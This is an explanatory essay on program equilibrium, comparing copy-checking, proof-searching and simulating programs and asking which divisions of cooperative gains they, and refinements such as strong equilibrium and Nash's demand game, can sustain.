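Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale. An estate agent's office holds a large, perhaps infinite, stock of contracts, and the buyer and the seller may each sign any of them. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $300,000 and the buyer would pay up to $340,000. Both signing the same contract at any price in between is then an equilibrium, because either party would lose the sale by signing a different one. Every contract states a price, so neither party can agree to the sale without agreeing to a price.

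Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine that parties with so many contracts to choose from would sign the same one without talking first. They think it fairly likely that the parties would do so if they could talk, even if nothing they said was binding. This seems right about the wording. If two programmers want the same target, one can send the other a text, and neither has a reason to deceive the other about it. Each also wants to keep to the agreement, because a different text would bring punishment. But talking doesn't by itself settle whether the buyer and the seller sign at $310,000 or $330,000. They would have to bargain over the price, and the folk theorem does not describe how.

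Using a lottery still requires the players to choose a split. Kalai and colleagues discuss a custody dispute in which two parents get (3, 2) or (2, 3), depending on who receives custody, and nothing if both insist or both yield. A contract that tosses a fair coin gives each parent 2.5 on average, but the parents have to choose it over contracts with a weighted coin, which would divide the gains differently. In the running example, a fair coin toss between High-A and High-B gives each player 2.83 on average. Both would do better with Middle, because the efficient frontier bends outward at (3, 3).

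### Writing a rule instead of a number

A programmer could replace the constant in the program with a rule that works out a fair division of any game. *Freaky Fairness*, a post by the user cousin_it on the internet forum LessWrong, describes such a program. It assumes that payoffs are in money and that players can pay each other afterwards. The reply *Freaky unfairness*, by the user benelliott, sets out its steps:

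1. Work out how much each group of players could secure by itself.
2. Treat players who have submitted an exact copy of this program as friends, and all others as enemies.
3. If there are no enemies, play for the largest total payoff, then share it out according to the Shapley value.
4. If there are enemies, hold them to what they could secure as a group.

The Shapley value gives each player the average of what it adds to the total when the players join one by one in random order. With two players, A is equally likely to join first, adding what A could get alone, or second, adding the total minus what B could get alone. The division therefore depends on how we define what a player could get alone. The table below gives the values from cousin_it's example in dollars, with the example's two small variable amounts set at two cents.

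| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 4, 1 | 2, 4 |
| **A plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3.02, 2.02 |

The largest total payoff is 6, when A plays top and B plays right. One method of dividing it uses what each player can guarantee by moving first. A can guarantee 2 by playing top, and B can guarantee 2.02 by playing right. A's Shapley value is then the average of 2 and 6 − 2.02, or 2.99, and B gets 3.01. The other method uses what each player can get by moving second, which is at least 3.02 for A and at least 3 for B. A's Shapley value is then the average of 3.02 and 6 − 3, or 3.01, and B gets 2.99, so the larger share goes to A instead of B.

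If the players may randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the two methods agree, and each player can secure about 2.51. But cousin_it still found the result odd, because the exact division depends on the bottom-right cell. If that cell held 3 and 2, each player could secure 2.50 and they would share the 6 equally. A small increase in A's payoff there shifts the division slightly in A's favour, even though the players would never choose that cell and could get the same 3 and 2 from a lottery over the other three.

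Even tiny differences matter because the program checks for exact copies. If two programmers both wanted a Shapley division but disagreed about the method, they would submit different texts, and neither program would recognize the other as a copy. If each program then held the other player to about 2.51, both players would lose nearly 50 cents over a two-cent difference. In the comments, cousin_it joked that on a naive reading of the post all future AIs would have to use the same coding convention, and asked whether it would be tabs or spaces. The discussion also mentions that programs could follow any rule the programmers agreed on, even a game of chess for the money. The programmers would then have to agree on the rule instead of the split.

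The post also wrongly claimed that no group of players could gain by abandoning the program together. In benelliott's counterexample, three players each nominate someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. The program would split the prize equally, giving each player $100. But two players who submit something else can nominate one of themselves and take $150 each, and the third cannot stop them. No other division would prevent this, because none gives every pair the full $300. In a 2011 update, cousin_it conceded the mistake and called the result "way less applicable than I'd thought".

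The Shapley program still gives an ordinary equilibrium, in which no single player gains by switching. The reply calls this equilibrium "one of infinitely many". The Shapley program therefore meets the same condition as a program that gives one player nearly everything. When a commenter asked about games where players cannot pay each other, such as the running example, cousin_it expected several efficient equilibria, with no clear way to say which was better.

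Equilibrium does not require any other standard of fairness either, though a programmer may write one into a program. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two efficient equilibria, which pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is an equilibrium even though no standard that treats the players alike could rank it above the first, because swapping the players' payoffs in the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both players than (1, 11).

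### Where the equivalence gives way

Choosing a program does not mean choosing a split in games with only one efficient, individually rational payoff point. If two players want only to choose the same action, and every match gives each of them 1, they may still have trouble coordinating, but they have nothing to divide. In a game where one player's gain always equals the other's loss, each player gets its minimax payoff, so there is no surplus.

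No Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception of this kind if the programs can randomise. If A always cooperates and B defects with a small probability, B gets more and A gets less than under mutual cooperation, but A still gets more than from mutual defection. If mutual cooperation is efficient, this gives a second split. If mutual cooperation is inefficient because both players would get more from a coin toss over who defects alone, weighting the coin slightly gives a second split.

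The choice of a split is hidden when programs can output only "cooperate" or "defect". Duclaux and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays nothing, using eight programs that always output one definite action. They found many equilibria, with different mixtures of programs, in which the programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who cooperates alone gets −1, less than it would get by defecting, so no pair of definite actions could split the gains unevenly. Their results can therefore show how programs reach cooperation, but not how they would divide its gains.

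Repeated play allows other splits even when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". In the ten-round matches of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, one player could defect in three rounds while the other always cooperates, so that the first averages 3.6 per round and the second 2.1. Before running these matches, they tested how well language models understand such programs, using 239 existing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They counted a strategy as cooperative only if it cooperated in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. A program that defected in three rounds as its part of an efficient deal would count as uncooperative, just like one that always defects.

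Stastny and colleagues observe that the games usually studied in multi-agent learning have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a standard example, two players move around a grid and cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. They designed a version in which cooperation can take more than one form. Some coins can be taken only by both players together, and others only by the player of the matching colour. Taking every joint coin gives the largest total but favours one player, so the other may think it fair to take some of its own coins without being punished. An instruction to cooperate in this game therefore has to specify how often that player may take its own coins.

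A program can also accept several targets, and then it does not settle the split by itself. Suppose all programs share a common text, and each adds a list of the targets its principal will accept. If A's list contains (3.67, 2) and (3, 3), and B's contains (3, 3) and (2, 3.67), the programs can play (3, 3), the only target on both lists. Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for agents that can follow more than one standard in this way, and found that such agents cooperate more often in bargaining problems.

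The common text still needs a rule for lists that share more than one target. Suppose that it then picks (3, 3), and that each player either accepts all three targets or insists on its favourite:

| | B accepts all three | B insists on (2, 3.67) |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts all three** | 3, 3 | 2, 3.67 |
| **A insists on (3.67, 2)** | 3.67, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B accepts everything, A gains 0.67 by insisting, so the top-left cell is not an equilibrium. When each player submits one definite program, the equilibria are the two cells in which one player insists and the other accepts everything. Flexibility prevents some mismatches, but it also gives the other side a reason to be inflexible. Demski similarly warns that players who accept any improvement on mutual defection will also accept poor deals. Stastny and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off, in which an agent that cooperates with more kinds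 of partner is also easier to exploit. A flexible program therefore does not determine the split by itself, but an efficient equilibrium between two such programs still does.

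## Do sturdier or costlier programs support fewer splits?

Copy-checking programs can make every split an equilibrium, but two of them will fail to cooperate if their texts differ by even a few spaces, and programmers who work separately will rarely write identical texts. Researchers have therefore designed sturdier programs, which respond to how the other program behaves rather than how it is written. Running a program also takes time, which could rule out some equilibria. Requiring sturdiness or accounting for running time might reduce the number of splits that programs can support, perhaps to one.

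Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on such programs, told Filan (2026) in the podcast episode *49* that sturdiness is an intuitive idea that the papers on it don't define formally. An extra space in the other program's code clearly should not matter. It is less clear how a program should treat another that defects 5 per cent more often than expected, which is partly a question about how to divide the gains.

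### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a player facing FairBot gets at most 3.

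It is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It applies to any statement P:

> If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they also prove P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true".

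1. Suppose L is provable. The axioms can then also prove that L is provable, and these two facts together give a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. That conclusion is L itself, so we have just proved L.
4. Since L is provable, P follows from step 2.

Now suppose A and B submit FairBots that they have written in different ways.

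1. If there is a proof that A's program cooperates, B's program finds it and cooperates. The same holds with A and B exchanged.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate also proves that each of them does. So if "both cooperate" is provable, both cooperate.
3. The axioms can prove step 2, because it follows from the definitions of the programs. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove that both cooperate.
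4. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

Two FairBots can't both defect, because FairBot cooperates when it proves that its opponent will cooperate and has no corresponding rule for a proof of defection. The two programs don't need identical text. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages, and often even if they used different axioms.

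A practical version has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, and report an earlier result by Andrew Critch and colleagues that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues also translated the theory of these programs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

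FairBot aims at (3, 3), as do the other published programs of this kind. But the same reasoning works for other splits. For (2, 3.67), the players could submit these programs:

- A's program cooperates if it can prove that B's program cooperates with probability at least 2/3. Otherwise it defects.
- B's program cooperates with probability 2/3 if it can prove that A's program is certain to cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

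By Löb's theorem, both programs find their proofs and the players get (2, 3.67). If B switched to a program that cooperated less often, A's program would find no proof and would defect, so B would get at most 1. If A switched to a program that sometimes defected, B's program would always defect. Changing the probability from 2/3 gives the other splits on this edge of the frontier, and swapping the players' roles gives those on the other edge. The axioms also cover programs that randomise because, as Oesterheld explains, we can treat the random bits as an extra input to an otherwise deterministic program.

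Searching for proofs therefore removes no splits from the running example. But Oesterheld notes that the published methods do not establish Tennenholtz's theorem for every number of players. These methods may also be impractical because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate each other

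Simulation avoids the need for proofs, but two programs that always simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each also has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further. The chain therefore ends in cooperation, and each program in it copies that action, so both cooperate. The program resembles tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

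In the running example, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if the probability ε is at most 1/3. Suppose A occasionally defects against this program. Each defection raises A's payoff by 2, but B's program copies it with probability 1 − ε, and each copied defection lowers A's payoff by 3.

Oesterheld later asked whether sturdy programs of different kinds cooperate with each other, and compared four:

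- FairBot
- a variant that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate if it does
- PrudentBot, designed by Barasz and colleagues, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against "always defect"
- the simulating program

PrudentBot's extra test lets it defect against a program that always cooperates, which earns it 5 where FairBot gets 3. All four programs cooperate with each other, and every pair is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. This requires adjusting PrudentBot to tolerate a program that cooperates with "always defect" with probability ε, as the simulating program does. None of the four can establish cooperation with a copy-checking program, which defects against all of them.

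This is good evidence that players can cooperate without agreeing on a text or even on a method. But all four programs are designed to reach (3, 3). Suppose A submits FairBot, and B submits the program above that cooperates with probability 2/3. Because B's program sometimes defects, FairBot cannot prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects. B's program then defects as well, and each player gets 1. Players who submit sturdy programs can therefore still fail to cooperate if they aim for different splits.

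Oesterheld's simulating program also has a more general form for other two-player games, which applies any chosen rule to the one action its simulation produces. In the running example, this form supports only one split, (3, 3). At every other split, one player always cooperates and the other sometimes defects. Suppose A always cooperates. B's program will sometimes defect in the simulation, and A's program must cooperate anyway, because the split allows B those defections. A's program therefore cooperates whatever the simulation produces, so B can defect every time and get 5. Cooper and colleagues found the same limitation in a game about trust.

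### Simulating a whole history

Cooper and colleagues removed this limitation by letting programs reconstruct a longer history. In their first version, all programs see the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one that is smaller than ε. This count, *T*, is the number of earlier steps in an imaginary repeated game.
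2. If *T* is 0, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it works out what every program, including itself, did at each earlier step. It does this by running the programs on the same list with some of the first numbers removed.
4. It then chooses an action based on the whole history.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the list begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so *T* is 2. The program first runs all the programs on the list that starts at 0.04 to get their opening moves, then on the list that starts at 0.35 to get their responses to those moves. Finally, it plays the third step itself. Simulated programs always receive a shorter list, so the process ends.

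Only the last step affects the payoffs, but a program cannot detect whether it is playing that step or being simulated. Similarly, players in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round don't know whether the current round is the last. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs' expected payoffs match a weighted average of the payoffs in the rounds of such a game, where each round has 1 − ε times the weight of the one before.

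The programs can therefore use strategies from repeated games. To reach the split (2, 3.67), A's program can always cooperate while B's program defects in about every third step, on a schedule written into both programs. A's program has access to the full history, so it can detect any unscheduled defection and defect permanently afterward.

A full folk theorem holds for these programs when they share random numbers. Every outcome that is feasible with correlation and gives each player more than its minimax payoff is an equilibrium for a small enough ε. In the running example, this covers every split except the two ends, (1, 4.33) and (4.33, 1), where one player has no surplus.

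More lopsided splits need a smaller ε, just as they need more patient players in repeated games. A smaller ε means a longer history and more computation. The number of simulations also multiplies at each level, so the expected running time is infinite for small ε unless the programs store and reuse results. If they do, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

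The method also works for more than two players. In one of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can cooperate or transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. Player 1 has to punish whoever defected first, since punishing the wrong player would transfer 3 to the offender. If player 1's program simulates only player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 may have been punishing player 3, but the full history shows who defected first.

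### When the programs share no random numbers

If each program has its own list of random numbers, the programs are usually at different steps, and a player can exploit this. Suppose A's program looks at the random number just after the one that ends its count, and defects if that number is below some value *x*. B's program never removes this number when it simulates A's program, so within one set of simulations A's program defects at every step or at none. But the simulations use B's random numbers, while A's real action depends on A's own list, so B's program punishes with probability about *x* whether or not A is really defecting.

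Consider the split (1.2, 4.2), at which A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability 0.4. Suppose A uses this trick with *x* = 1/4. If we ignore the small effect of ε, A's payoffs are:

| | B plays its part | B punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1.2 (56.25% of the time) | 0 (18.75%) |
| **A defects** | 2.6 (18.75%) | 1 (6.25%) |

The average is 1.225, so A does slightly better than 1.2, and the split is not an equilibrium.

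Cooper and colleagues give general conditions for when this kind of deviation is profitable, which apply to every split at which A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability *q*. If A rarely defects, each unpunished defection raises its payoff by 1 + *q*, and each punishment that arrives while A is cooperating lowers its payoff by 3*q*. The two are about equally frequent, so A benefits from defecting if 1 + *q* is greater than 3*q*, that is, if *q* is less than 1/2. A's payoff, 3*q*, is then less than 1.5. For any *q* above 1/2, the conditions guarantee an equilibrium. B never has a reason to deviate this way, since it would gain 2*q* from each unpunished defection and lose 4 − *q* from each punishment.

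The surviving splits thus run from (1.5, 4) through (3, 3) to (4, 1.5), although the conditions do not determine whether the two end points survive. Three-quarters of the original line remains, including (2, 3.67). Splits that give one player less than half a point of surplus disappear.

The result depends on how a player's payoff combines the effects of the two actions. Suppose a lone defector got 4 instead of 5. Each player's payoff would then be the sum of two separate amounts, 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the player itself defects. Cooper and colleagues call such payoffs additively separable. With these payoffs, only the frequency of punishments and defections matters, not whether they coincide, and every split that gives both players more than 1 is an equilibrium again. The example with players 1, 2 and 3 also has separable payoffs, so all three can cooperate without shared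 random numbers if ε is below 1/6. In the running example, a defection gains more while the other player cooperates, so A benefits when punishments don't coincide with its defections.

Players may be able to create the shared random numbers themselves by putting random seeds in their programs and combining them as in a jointly controlled lottery. But a finite seed produces a finite number of steps, and a program that detected it was at the last possible step could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this to matter little with long seeds but leave the question open.

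### What better simulations can and cannot recover

Other ways of simulating can recover some of the lost equilibria. Suppose a sender can keep $3 or send it to a receiver, which doubles it to $6. The receiver then returns $4 or keeps everything. Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' standard program cannot sustain the outcome in which the sender gets $4 and the receiver $2. If the sender's program simulates the receiver's only once, a receiver who keeps everything a quarter of the time is sent the money with probability 3/4 and then keeps $3 on average, so it expects $2.25. If the sender's program instead runs two simulations with different random numbers, and sends the money only if both return $4, the same receiver expects only $1.69. The receiver then does best by always returning $4, which earns it $2. The receiver's program simulates nothing, so the sender's program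 can simulate it any number of times.

This trick does not carry over directly to the running example, where each player has to watch the other. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether some other simulating program could support outcomes like the lost splits. Their negative results do not rule out such a program.

They do prove that simulation without shared random numbers cannot achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their example has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces:

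- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any pirates defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing.
- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal division and each pirate gets 9.
- A single lawyer has no effect on a defector.

Copy-checking programs can sustain (10, 10, 10) by hiring lawyers against any pirate who submits a different text. Simulating programs cannot sustain this outcome, because each can detect only deviations that occur at a smaller simulation depth than its own. This depth is the number of simulations nested inside one another, and it varies with the program's random numbers.

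Let *d* be the largest number such that pirate 1's program reaches depth *d* or more at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it does. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 at least three-quarters of the time, which averages at least 10.5, so the other two must both hire lawyers. Because an unpunished defection gains pirate 1 four gold pieces and a punishment costs only one, pirate 2 must detect the defection at least three-quarters of the time, even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth *d* + 1 that often. But pirate 2 could defect whenever its program reaches depth *d* + 1. By the same argument, pirate 1's program must then reach depth *d* + 2 at least three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of *d*.

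Losing shared random numbers removes the equal split here, whereas in the running example it removes the most lopsided ones. The outcome (14, 14, 0) survives because three programs that always defect produce it, and no pirate can gain by switching. It is also efficient, although pirate 3 gets nothing. Restricting players to simulation therefore does not favour even divisions in general.

### Paying for computation

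So far, computation has not reduced the players' payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) multiplies each player's payoff by δ<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of steps that player's program takes and δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10<sup>−12</sup>, so a million steps would reduce the payoff by about a millionth. A player whose program never stops gets nothing, so there is no need for a separate rule against endless loops.

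Fortnow's programs run a jointly controlled lottery like that of Kalai and colleagues, with each player's random string written into its program. If the programs differ in anything but these strings, each simulates the other and plays the action that gives its opponent the lowest payoff. This protects the lottery from a program written to read and exploit the other's string, because that program's text would differ and trigger the punishment.

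As δ approaches 1, equilibria of this kind come arbitrarily close to every split of the running example. For a fixed δ, a player can always save time by submitting "always defect", which takes almost no computation and earns about 1. A player will therefore accept a split only if the surplus it gives them makes up for the payoff lost by running the longer program. If that loss were 1 per cent of the payoff, a player would need at least 1.01, so only splits at the very ends of the line would be ruled out.

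In some games, the range of possible divisions even grows. In the game with fighting options, a player could secure 2 by choosing a fighting style at random. Fortnow allows players to randomise between programs, but the programs themselves must be predictable. The punishing program can therefore detect the other program's fighting style and hold its player to 1. The possible divisions of the prize then range from nearly (1, 9) to nearly (9, 1), compared with (2, 8) to (8, 2) before.

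Penalties for running time matter more when a player has nothing to gain. Fortnow gives a game in which player 1 gets at most 1 and can guarantee it by playing "up". Without a penalty, payoffs of (1, 3) are possible if player 1 plays "down" some of the time. With any penalty at all, player 1 would do better by playing "up" immediately, and player 2 would respond by taking 5.

Sturdy programs are more vulnerable than copy-checkers when computation reduces a player's payoff. Against FairBot, "always cooperate" earns the same 3 as another FairBot would, without a proof search. If searching reduces the payoff at all, A would switch to "always cooperate" and B would then do best by always defecting, so two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. The same is true of two copies of Oesterheld's simulating program. PrudentBot defects against "always cooperate", but it cooperates with a program that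 cooperates unless the other text is exactly "always defect". That program also needs no proof search, and B could exploit it with a differently worded program that always defects. Copy-checkers avoid the problem because a player who removes the check also changes the text, so the two programs no longer match.

### Restrictions that leave only one split

In repeated play, where players see each other's actions but not each other's programs, even a slight preference for simpler programs can rule out almost every split. Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein studied this effect in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988). Their players choose machines with a limited number of internal states, and if two machines earn the same payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states.

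If a split has A always cooperating and B sometimes defecting, A's machine needs extra states to track which defections the split allows. But as long as B sticks to the schedule, A's machine only ever cooperates. A would therefore replace it with a simpler machine that cooperates regardless, and B would then defect every time. Mutual cooperation can survive if the players begin with a round of mutual defection, because each machine then needs its punishing state for that round. If the players are patient, that first round barely lowers their overall payoffs. In the running example, (3, 3) is the only split that remains.

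A limit on the number of programs has a less definite effect. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about finite sets of devices implies that any finite set omits some outcomes of the running example, but the splits that remain depend on which lotteries the set includes. If probabilities must be multiples of 1/10, 13 splits remain. If they must be multiples of 1/2, three remain, and without lotteries only (3, 3) does.

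Three restrictions thus each reduce the running example to the single split (3, 3): simulating only one action, preferring simpler machines in repeated play, and ruling out lotteries. They select it because it is the only split the players can reach by each playing one definite action. Fairness plays no part, since the same restrictions could still select mutual cooperation if it gave A a surplus of 0.5 and B a surplus of 3.5. In the example of two assistants arranging a meeting, both of the slots over which their principals disagree survive all three restrictions, because two programs that always choose the same slot need no lotteries, simulations or punishments.

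## Do stricter equilibrium tests or uncertainty single out one split?

Most restrictions on programs leave many splits available. Game theorists can also narrow a large set of equilibria by requiring more than the usual condition that no player can gain by switching alone. For instance, they may require that no group can gain by switching together, or that the equilibrium survives when players are slightly unsure of something.

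### Efficiency and group deviations

The mildest extra requirement is efficiency. It removes mutual defection and other wasteful equilibria, such as the one where the players choose at random among High-A, Middle and High-B and average 1.53. It doesn't rule out any split, because splits are efficient by definition.

A stricter test, called strong equilibrium, requires that no group of players can gain by changing their programs together. With two players, this means that neither A nor B can gain by changing programs alone, which is the ordinary equilibrium condition, and that they can't both gain by changing together, which is efficiency. Every split in the running example meets both conditions.

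With three players, pairs matter too. Suppose that three players can share $300 if they all work together, and that any two can secure *v* dollars between them whatever the third player's program does. A division survives only if every pair receives at least *v*, so no player can receive more than 300 − *v*. The effect depends on *v*:

| What any two can secure | Divisions that survive |
|---|---|
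| $0 | all |
| $180 | those that give each player between $60 and $120 |
| $200 | only $100 each |
| more than $200 | none |

The majority vote that defeated the Shapley program is the extreme case, because any two players could take the whole $300. Where a single division survives, it need not be equal. If A and B can secure $240 together, A and C $200, and B and C $160, the only surviving division gives A $140, B $100 and C $60. The test favours players who can secure more when paired with just one of the others.

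*Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) studies this kind of stability with mediators. A mediator is a reliable party that follows a rule fixed in advance and plays on behalf of everyone who authorises it, though players can still play for themselves. Kalai and colleagues note that mediators resemble their own commitment devices. The paper proves that mediators can make desirable outcomes stable against groups in a rich class of settings. For routing problems, *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) identifies a natural class of mediators that can do this for outcomes that are both fair and efficient. In both papers, the designer starts with an outcome and looks for a mediator that protects it, so neither result implies that protection against groups would lead players to a fair outcome if nobody had chosen it first.

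### Dominated programs

One program weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every program the other player might submit, and better against at least one. It seems reasonable to expect players not to submit weakly dominated programs.

The test works well in the divorce example of Kalai and colleagues, where hiring a flexible lawyer weakly dominates both hiring a tough one and hiring none. Removing dominated choices therefore leaves only (3, 3). But the example allows only one way to cooperate, so there were no other cooperative splits to rule out.

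Suppose the players can choose High-A, Middle, High-B, "always defect" or "always cooperate". Middle weakly dominates both unconditional programs, so the test rules out mutual defection. None of the three copy-checking programs is dominated, because each is the only best reply to itself. The test therefore doesn't determine which of their three equilibria the players reach.

If the players can submit any program at all, the test removes nothing. Take any program X, however foolish. B could submit this program:

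> If the other program's text is X, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

For any program X that A might submit, there is an opposing program that cooperates if A's text is exactly X and defects otherwise. Against that program, A gets at least 3 by submitting X and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so no other program does at least as well as X against every opponent. Even "always cooperate" therefore survives a test that eliminates dominated programs.

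### Symmetry

In the running example, requiring equal payoffs selects (3, 3) only if the outcome must also be efficient, because mutual defection and the random choice that averages 1.53 also give both players the same payoff.

Requiring both players to submit the same program would not be enough. Two copies of High-B pay (2, 3.67), because each copy checks which player submitted it. The requirement has to either apply to the payoffs or forbid programs from using the player's number.

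Now suppose B gets 7 instead of 5 for defecting alone, and all other payoffs stay the same. We will call this the altered game. Each player's minimax payoff is still 1 and mutual cooperation is still efficient, but the splits now run from (1, 5.67) through (3, 3) to (4.33, 1). B now gains more than A from defecting alone, and symmetry doesn't determine whether B should receive more because of it.

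### Small mistakes and computable strategies

Another common test is whether an equilibrium survives when players occasionally make mistakes. In the three-program table, suppose A expects B to submit High-B but thinks B may submit Middle by mistake with probability ε. A gains 1 above the mismatch payoff with probability 1 − ε by submitting High-B, or 2 with probability ε by submitting Middle, so A should keep to High-B unless ε is more than a third. The other matching cells also survive small mistakes, so the test removes none of them.

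Mistakes can have much larger effects if players can use them to send signals. *Cooperation and Effective Computability* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1995) studies common interest games, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The players repeat the game forever without discounting the future, using only strategies that a computer program can carry out. If the mistakes are small, computable and include enough different programs, only the best pair of payoffs survives.

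Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, gives a simpler version. The players exchange one message each and then play once. In one example, they get 3 each if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Without messages, both choosing the second action is an equilibrium that survives small mistakes. To escape from it, a player can use a program that works as follows:

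1. It lists programs that would sometimes fail to choose the first action. It stops when the unlisted ones are, in total, much less likely to occur by mistake than this program itself.
2. It simulates each listed program to find out what message that program would send.
3. It sends a message that differs from all of these, and from the usual equilibrium message.
4. It chooses the first action, whatever the other player's message.

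The other player can work out that the message came either from an unlisted program or from one that will choose the first action. In this example, the first action is the better reply if the sender will choose it with a probability above 40 per cent, so the other player will choose it as long as the unlisted programs are no more likely than the signalling program. Since a player can get almost 3 by signalling, an equilibrium with a payoff of 2 cannot survive. The signalling program can take account of its own probability because of a standard result about programs that refer to themselves. *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) extends the repeated version to any finite number of players, who signal one after another.

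The argument depends on a shared interest in responding to the signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without code-reading, a player convinced that the other will cooperate does best by defecting. Anderlini makes this point and contrasts the model with those of McAfee and Howard, whose programs must reveal their actual code.

Code-reading removes the temptation to defect, but signals sent before play still don't select a split. Suppose the players exchange messages before choosing among High-A, Middle and High-B. If A could convince B that A would submit High-A, B's best reply would be High-A, and A would get 3.67. B could likewise get 3.67 by convincing A that B would submit High-B. In a common interest game both signals lead to the same outcome, but here no outcome gives both players what their signals would secure. If both players can signal this way, no equilibrium exists.

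Even for common interest games, the result depends on which mistakes are possible. Anderlini's conditions exclude infinitely many uncooperative programs. Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, argue that the repeated-game result comes from such limits on the players' beliefs, not from computability alone. They give each cooperative strategy a twin that behaves the same while the other player sticks to the bad equilibrium but punishes any departure forever. If the twins are much more likely than the originals, no signal can make it seem safe to start cooperating.

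### Nash's demand game

John Nash proposed a form of uncertainty that does select a division when interests conflict. In the demand game from his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each player names a payoff. If the two demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. If not, both get a disagreement payoff. Nash also let the players choose threats beforehand, which determine the disagreement payoffs. Here we take the threats to be mutual defection, so each player gets 1 if the demands are incompatible.

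Let *a* and *b* be the amounts above 1 that A and B demand. Any split is an equilibrium, because a player who demands more loses everything above 1, and a player who demands less gets less. The game therefore has many equilibria, as the program game does. Nash wanted to choose between them by "studying their relative stabilities" (quoted in Duman and Trockel 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*).

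Suppose the players aren't quite sure where the efficient frontier lies. Let *h*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the demands are compatible. It is 1 for demands that the players could certainly meet, and it falls smoothly but quickly towards 0 beyond the frontier. A now chooses *a* to maximise *a* × *h*(*a*, *b*), and B chooses *b* to maximise *b* × *h*(*a*, *b*). We can find an equilibrium as follows:

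1. Find the pair of demands that maximises *a* × *b* × *h*(*a*, *b*).
2. Hold B's demand fixed at this pair. Multiplying A's expected gain by the constant *b* doesn't change which *a* is best, so A is already making its best demand. The same is true for B, and the pair is an equilibrium.
3. On the frontier itself, *h* is 1. The maximum in step 1 is therefore at least as large as the largest product *a* × *b* that any split offers.
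4. As the uncertainty shrinks, *h* becomes tiny except very close to the feasible demands. The pair from step 1 must then approach the split with the largest product of gains.

This split is called the Nash bargaining solution. In the running example it is (3, 3), where the product is 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 1 × 2.67 = 2.67 at (2, 3.67).

The players would leave (2, 3.67) because raising demands is riskier for B than for A. Along this edge of the frontier, *a* + 1.5*b* = 5, and at (2, 3.67) *a* is 1 and 1.5*b* is 4. Raising A's demand by 1 per cent therefore adds 0.01 to the total, while raising B's by 1 per cent adds 0.04. When the risk of failure depends on how far the total exceeds 5, B's increase is four times as risky as A's. A player has no reason to change its demand only when asking for 1 per cent more would lower the chance of success by about 1 per cent. That cannot be true of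 both players here, so either A gains by asking for more or B gains by asking for less.

The demands therefore move towards (3, 3). They stop there because the frontier bends, and beyond the bend A's increases are the riskier ones. Rasmusen gives a similar intuition for a related model, that the party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to demand more.

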